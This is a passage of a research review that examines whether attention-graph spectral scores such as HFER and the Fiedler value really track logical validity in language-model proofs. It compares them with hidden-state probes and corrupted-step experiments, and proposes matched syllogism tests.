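Researchers argued about what attention weights mean well before anyone used them to check proofs. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the words that receive the most attention are the ones responsible for a model's output. Their main models were bidirectional LSTMs followed by a single attention layer, rather than transformers. A bidirectional LSTM processes a text word by word in both directions. The tasks included sentiment classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from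 another.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word's representation. The average rank correlation with this measure was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For a simpler model that represents each word independently of the others, it was between 0.48 and 0.84.

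*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that the input to an attention module is not necessarily the input to the model. An LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before the attention layer, so the weight on one word may reflect content from another. In a transformer, every layer after the first attends to hidden states that already mix several tokens. A large attention weight on a premise's last token could therefore mean that the model is drawing on that premise, an earlier one, or both.

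Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the model. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but a very different set highlighted "was" and produced essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that attention weights should not be treated as explanations.

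Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with the rest of the network, so it would not produce weights chosen by hand for one text. They also argued that attention may be one of several explanations, so finding another does not refute it.

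"Attention is not not Explanation" tested how much attention mattered by training models with equal attention weights on every word. On a news dataset, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and the share of cases found) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so learned attention weights could explain little of the model's performance there. For diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

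In another test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network reached an F1 score of 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. It reached only 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The LSTM's weights therefore held information about which words mattered, even though other weights could support similar predictions.

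Later work narrowed the question but did not settle it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to know which input words matter should use input saliency methods, which are designed to measure this. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether showing people the attention weights increased their trust in a model and their reliance on it, using only tasks on which attention agrees well with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. Their result concerns how people use the weights, not whether the weights are faithful to the computation. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), says that raw attention is not enough to fully explain predictions and that the debate is unlikely to end soon.

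Both sides agree that a large attention weight does not by itself show that a token was important. Even a perfect measure of importance would not be enough to check reasoning. It could show that the model relied on the rhombus premise to reach its conclusion, but not whether the premise supports that conclusion.

### Predicting errors without representing them

A score can still predict errors despite these limits. A model may spread its attention thinly when it has lost track of an argument, and it may also make more invalid steps then. In that case, the Fiedler value could be a useful warning sign, although it holds no information about which premise the model used or the premise's content. Jain and Wallace's results don't rule this out, because a score can correlate with errors even if attention weights don't explain them.

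How well a score predicts errors depends on which errors occur. Suppose a share q of the invalid steps have the same distribution of scores as valid steps, as premise swaps or arithmetic slips might, and the score detects the remaining invalid steps with an AUROC of a. Then

overall AUROC = q/2 + (1 − q)a

If the AUROC on detectable errors is a = 0.9, the overall AUROC is 0.86 when the score cannot detect a tenth of the errors, 0.70 when it cannot detect half, and 0.58 when it cannot detect four-fifths. A result from one benchmark may therefore not hold on another with a different mix of errors, even if the model and the score stay the same.

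Noël writes that his scores track logical coherence. This is a claim about representation as well as prediction, so accuracy alone can't establish it. A high HFER may be a reason to reread a proof, but a reviewer can't tell from it which premise is missing.

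## Whether the signals follow logic when content is held fixed

A score can predict errors because it correlates with anything that tends to accompany them, such as odd phrasing or an unfamiliar topic. If Noël's scores track logical coherence, as he claims, they should also change with validity when everything else stays the same. An experiment could test this directly, and results from studies designed for other purposes give some idea of how hard the test would be to pass.

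### What a score would have to do

A score that follows logic should meet these requirements:

- It changes in a consistent direction when a small edit makes a valid argument invalid.
- It stays nearly the same when an edit changes the wording, topic or length but leaves validity alone.
- It does not depend on whether the conclusion is believable.

Whether two signal values count as "nearly the same" depends on how much breaking the argument changes the signal. For example, if breaking an argument raises HFER by 0.05 and rewording it raises HFER by 0.04, no threshold can reliably separate broken arguments from reworded ones. Noël's corrupted-proof control comes closest to a minimal edit, but deleting steps changed the length of the proofs as well as their logic.

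Believability needs its own test because people often accept invalid arguments when they already believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, and a model trained on human writing could easily learn it.

### Four arguments made from the same words

A two-by-two design separates validity from believability. In these syllogisms "blickets" is an invented word, so none of the premises is obviously true or false:

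| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All nurses are blickets. All blickets are adults. So all nurses are adults. | All adults are blickets. All blickets are nurses. So all adults are nurses. |
| Invalid | All adults are blickets. All blickets are nurses. So all nurses are adults. | All nurses are blickets. All blickets are adults. So all adults are nurses. |

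Each pair of premises appears once in a valid argument and once in an invalid one, and so does each conclusion. All four arguments use the same words the same number of times. A score that depended only on the premises, only on the conclusion or only on the vocabulary therefore could not separate valid from invalid arguments.

For a score such as HFER, where high values are supposed to be suspect, the possible explanations predict different patterns:

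| Argument | If the score follows validity | If it follows plausibility | If it follows the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | Low | Low | Low |
| Valid, unbelievable | Low | High | High |
| Invalid, believable | High | Low | High |
| Invalid, unbelievable | High | High | Low |

The uncertainty column is based on the assumption that a model is least certain when logic and belief conflict. A model that relied entirely on belief might not be uncertain about any of the four cases. Noël suggests that the scores reflect a model's "implicit certainty about its own reasoning". If so, they should match the uncertainty column, and they would miss invalid arguments that the model accepts with confidence.

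Real scores will probably mix these patterns, so the analysis has to estimate each effect separately. Write VB, VU, IB and IU for the average scores of the four kinds of argument, with V or I for valid or invalid and B or U for believable or unbelievable:

validity effect = (IB + IU)/2 − (VB + VU)/2

believability effect = (VU + IU)/2 − (VB + IB)/2

uncertainty effect = (VU + IB)/2 − (VB + IU)/2

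Suppose the averages are VB = 0.20, VU = 0.30, IB = 0.24 and IU = 0.34. The validity effect is 0.04, the believability effect is 0.10 and the uncertainty effect is 0. A researcher who compared only valid, believable arguments (VB) with invalid, unbelievable ones (IU) would find a difference of 0.14 and might attribute all of it to validity.

One surface cue remains in the four syllogisms. The conclusion starts with the text's first noun in both valid arguments and with the other ordinary noun in both invalid ones. An attention head that matches repeated patterns could respond to this difference without tracking logic. Adding versions with the premises in the opposite order fixes this. For example, "All blickets are adults. All nurses are blickets. So all nurses are adults" is still valid, but its conclusion no longer starts with the first ordinary noun in the text.

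Because of the causal mask, two arguments with the same premises produce identical attention until their conclusions diverge, at the third word of "So all nurses are adults". Averaging a score over the whole text would dilute any difference, so it makes sense to also compute the score for the conclusion's tokens alone. The test needs only about 34 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation, as long as the researcher has chosen the score, layer and direction on other arguments.

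Noël's proofs cover only part of this design. Every theorem in MiniF2F is meant to be true, so his data contain no valid arguments for conclusions that a model would treat as false.

### Rewording a sentence can move the scores as much as breaking a proof

Switching a sentence from active to passive does not change its meaning, so it should not affect the validity of an argument that contains it. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025) compares several grammatical changes in three model families. The active-to-passive switch had the largest and most reliable effect on the Fiedler value, while HFER showed no consistent pattern across models.

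The passive sentences in *Spectral Archaeology* show how inconsistent HFER is. In the table below, the middle column gives the change that Noël found when an English sentence became passive. The last column gives the difference between invalid and valid proofs at the layer where HFER has its largest published effect:

| Model | Change in HFER, active to passive | HFER, invalid minus valid proofs |
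|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (proofs: 1B model) | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.35 | +0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | About 0 | +0.08 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, making a sentence passive changes HFER by twice the difference between valid and invalid proofs, in the direction that counts as more valid. This change is not apparent from the Fiedler value, which falls by only 0.04. In Phi-3.5-mini, making a sentence passive changes HFER by almost as much as the difference between valid and invalid proofs, but towards invalid.

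The gap between the two groups of proofs is the wrong baseline for judging the Llama models, which look safe by comparison, because it also includes differences of authorship. When Noël corrupted human proofs, HFER at layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B rose by 0.022 and the Fiedler value fell by 0.022. Switching a sentence to the passive raises HFER by about 0.02 in the Llama models and lowers the Fiedler value by about 0.01. So rewording a sentence raises HFER about as much as damaging the logic of a proof does.

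These comparisons are rough because the sentences are much shorter than the proofs and the changes for passives apparently come from layers 2 to 5. Rewording the proofs themselves could have smaller effects.

Other changes of wording also affect the Fiedler value, at least in Phi-3-mini. It was about 0.90 for ordinary active sentences but only about 0.29 for sentences that began with an adverb or put the recipient before the object ("gave the man the book"). Questions starting with words like "who" or "what" raised it slightly. A single cutoff would therefore treat these sentences differently even though none of them contains an argument.

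### The claim that the signature comes from induction heads

The abstract of *Geometry of Reason* claims more than a correlation. In the conference listing, it says that "causal ablation confirms the signature traces induction-head circuits". Another ICML listing says that ablation shows the "functional health" of these circuits and establishes a mechanistic basis for the method, and the ICLR version makes the same claim.

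An induction head continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. If the text contains "Ann Lee" and later "Ann" again, the head attends to the earlier "Lee" and makes "Lee" more likely to come next. To show that such heads produce the difference in signal between valid and invalid proofs, a researcher would have to disable them and check whether the difference shrinks.

The June 2026 paper does not describe an experiment of this kind in the main text or the appendices. Its "Ablation Studies" section uses "ablation" in a broader sense common in machine learning, varying parts of a method to see how much each one matters. It covers different thresholds, proof lengths and problem difficulties. In one appendix, Noël calculates the scores from a single head per layer and gets a d of 2.54 instead of 3.00. This leaves the other heads out of the score, but the model still uses them to process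 the proof.

The limitations section also contradicts the abstract by calling the method "Diagnostic, not causal". Noël may have run the experiment and left it out of the paper, and the code repository might contain it. Until he publishes the design and results, the claim has no evidence that a reader can check.

An adequate test would first need to find the induction heads. One way is to give the model a random sequence of tokens twice and look for heads that attend to whatever followed the current token the first time. The researcher would then disable those heads, recompute the scores for all the proofs, and do the same with an equal number of other heads from the same layers. The researcher would need to check whether the gap between valid and invalid proofs shrinks, because disabling almost any head will change the scores, which are calculated from the heads and the hidden states they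 help produce.

Even a successful experiment could not explain all of Noël's results. An induction head relies on an earlier layer to record, at each token, which token came before it, which is why Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer models but not one-layer ones. Induction heads therefore can't operate in the first layer, yet in the three Llama models HFER separates the proofs about as well there as in any later layer.

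Tracing the signature to induction heads would also make it less likely that the scores measure logic, because these heads respond to repetition, and valid and invalid arguments can both be repetitive. An induction-head explanation would fit Bao and colleagues' tests on repeating number sequences, where attention began to look regular after one full cycle, which is when an induction head would first find an earlier match.

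### An ablation experiment on passive sentences

In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël disabled parts of Phi-3 to study passive sentences rather than proofs. When he removed layer 2, the Fiedler value for active sentences fell to about 0.14, the level of passive ones. He then disabled the ten heads in that layer that most affected the Fiedler value, which lowered it to 0.15, compared with 0.20 when he disabled ten random heads.

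He later calls these induction heads, but he selected them by their influence on the Fiedler value, which doesn't test whether they continue earlier patterns. The experiment shows that certain heads keep the graph connected, but not whether a connected graph means better reasoning.

He also tried to repair the low connectivity. He calculated the average difference between the hidden states of active and passive sentences and added it back at layer 2, a technique called activation steering. He then measured how much of the lost connectivity returned and how much perplexity fell (lower is better):

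| Model | Lost connectivity recovered | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 36.2% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3B | 1.3% | 26.8% |

The model that recovered the least connectivity improved the most. Noël proposes two mechanisms to explain this, a repair in Phi-3 and a general boost in the other models, which had little connectivity to recover. Either way, prediction can improve a lot while the Fiedler value barely changes.

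He also reports that, on a single sentence, asking one model to reason step by step produced very low connectivity (a Fiedler value of about 0.02) but what he describes as excellent perplexity. One sentence is weak evidence, but the result counts against a method that treats low connectivity as a sign of bad reasoning.

### Trained probes on hidden states

Hidden states contain much more information than attention weights, so they show what a detector might achieve with better access to the model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of a solution. They labeled each solution by whether its final answer was wrong, not by whether it contained an invalid step. They trained on 100 problems from MATH and tested on 200 others.

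On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for checking whether five sampled answers agreed and 0.68 for the log-probability of the solution. The model's stated confidence was hardly informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

The signal is also present by the first reasoning step. On a smaller set of 89 solutions, a probe on that step had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the whole solution. A classifier that used word frequencies in the first step had an AUROC of only 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors internally, although the errors are hidden in the text.

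The first-step result has a simpler explanation. By the end of the first step, the hidden state already reflects the whole question, including how hard it is, and the model gets hard questions wrong more often. The first step itself may contain no error to detect. Word frequencies are also a weak way to analyze a mathematical text, so the gap of 0.20 doesn't show that a careful reader would miss the same signs.

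Yuan and colleagues checked for difficulty by generating five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe's advantage shrank considerably. The last column below converts their effect sizes to AUROC, assuming normally distributed scores:

| Model | AUROC across problems | Cohen's d within problems | Approximate AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
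| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.956 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.737 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.811 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.852 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

A positive d here means that wrong solutions scored as more suspect. Each comparison covers only 13 to 24 problems, so the figures are imprecise, and the negative d for DeepSeek is not statistically significant. But for Qwen2.5-3B, the drop from 0.95 to about 0.65 suggests that most of the signal reflected the problem rather than the solution. If that can happen to a trained probe with access to hidden states, HFER's AUROC of 0.96 on different theorems could shrink in the same way.

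The probe was also little help in choosing between solutions. With 12 solutions per problem, picking the one it rated safest gave 62% accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's pick was slightly less accurate than a random one.

### Whether the error signal is causal

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because they could not use it to improve the model's reasoning. When they removed the probe's error direction from the hidden states as the model wrote, accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Asking the model to revise suspect solutions did not help either, and accuracy rose by only one point even when they used the answer key to choose which ones to revise.

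They regard activation patching as the strongest test. It copies hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Fully replacing the new states lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 65% to 35%, and blending old and new states equally lowered it to zero.

Hidden states from another solution also carry that solution's wording and position, so inserting them can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the error signal. If the output becomes incoherent, the experiment can't show what the signal does in normal operation. Selecting among finished solutions doesn't test causation because it never changes the computation.

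Subtracting the error direction did raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 33% to 47% on problems that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. But all the figures for this model in that experiment are multiples of one-fifteenth, so the sample was probably 15 problems and the gain two extra correct answers, which could easily be chance. The experiments show that these interventions don't reliably improve accuracy, but they leave open whether the signal plays some causal role.

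### When a written step affects the answer

A bad step may also have no effect on what the model does next. To test this, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that reached the right answer in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Some edits changed a number or an operator, while others reversed a conclusion, contradicted a premise or confidently asserted a wrong answer.

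For Gemma-2-9B, they classified 21,238 continuations:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without edits | Continuations that followed the bad step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (subject knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On GSM8K, the model mostly ignored the corrupted step without comment and still reached the right answer, but on harder tasks it followed the corrupted step more often. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, while a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length followed corrupted steps less often overall.

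Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation to task difficulty and less than 1% to the kind of edit. One of their comparisons suggests the kind of edit can matter more. On multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, verbal edits led to a wrong answer in at most about 24% of cases, and numerical edits in 64.5%.

Final answers can be poor labels for invalid steps. About 96% of the corrupted GSM8K continuations reached the right answer, so grading by final answer would count those as sound. Researchers introduced the bad steps, so the rate may differ for errors the model makes on its own.

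Jia and Mu also trained probes on hidden states to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. Probes trained with labels from a keyword rule were 99.9% accurate, but the same kind of probe trained on the same hidden states with better labels from a language model was only 75.0% accurate. The keyword rule's mistakes depended on the kind of edit, and the first probes had learned to reproduce them. Near-perfect separation can therefore come from the way a dataset was labelled, which is also a concern with Noël's proofs.

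Their attempts to change the model's behaviour mostly failed, as Yuan's did. Steering along a single probe direction had no effect in 11,556 generations. Combining eight directions changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.

The edited solutions would be good for testing attention scores because each one has an original to compare it with and the location of the bad step is known. Comparing HFER before and after reversing a step's conclusion, and again after harmlessly rewording the same step, would test the first two requirements directly.

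### Why a detector can work without reading logic

A detector needs only a score that is reliably associated with errors. Suppose a model solves 100 familiar problems and 100 unfamiliar ones, and its reasoning is invalid on 10 of the familiar problems and 60 of the unfamiliar ones. A score that measures only familiarity would flag all the unfamiliar problems. It would catch 60 of the 70 invalid solutions and wrongly flag 40 of the 130 valid ones, for an AUROC of about 0.77. That matches the raw attention score's best result on word problems.

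But such a score would give the same value to a valid and an invalid solution to the same problem, and it would classify a fluent but invalid argument on a familiar topic as valid. It would also lose accuracy if a new version of the model made fewer mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

Whether a score tracks logical validity and whether the underlying signal is causal are separate questions. A model could represent validity accurately without using that information, so a score could track validity perfectly even though steering had no effect. Conversely, disabling a group of heads could ruin the model's reasoning simply because those heads help it process the text.

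A researcher can test the causal question more precisely by blocking particular connections. Adding minus infinity to the attention scores that link the conclusion to one premise stops every head from attending directly to that premise when the model processes the conclusion, and the softmax redistributes the weight among the remaining tokens. If the model relies on those links, blocking a premise that the conclusion needs should lower the probability of the right conclusion much more than blocking an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A small effect would not prove that the model didn't use the premise, because it could still get the information through other tokens that attended to the premise earlier.
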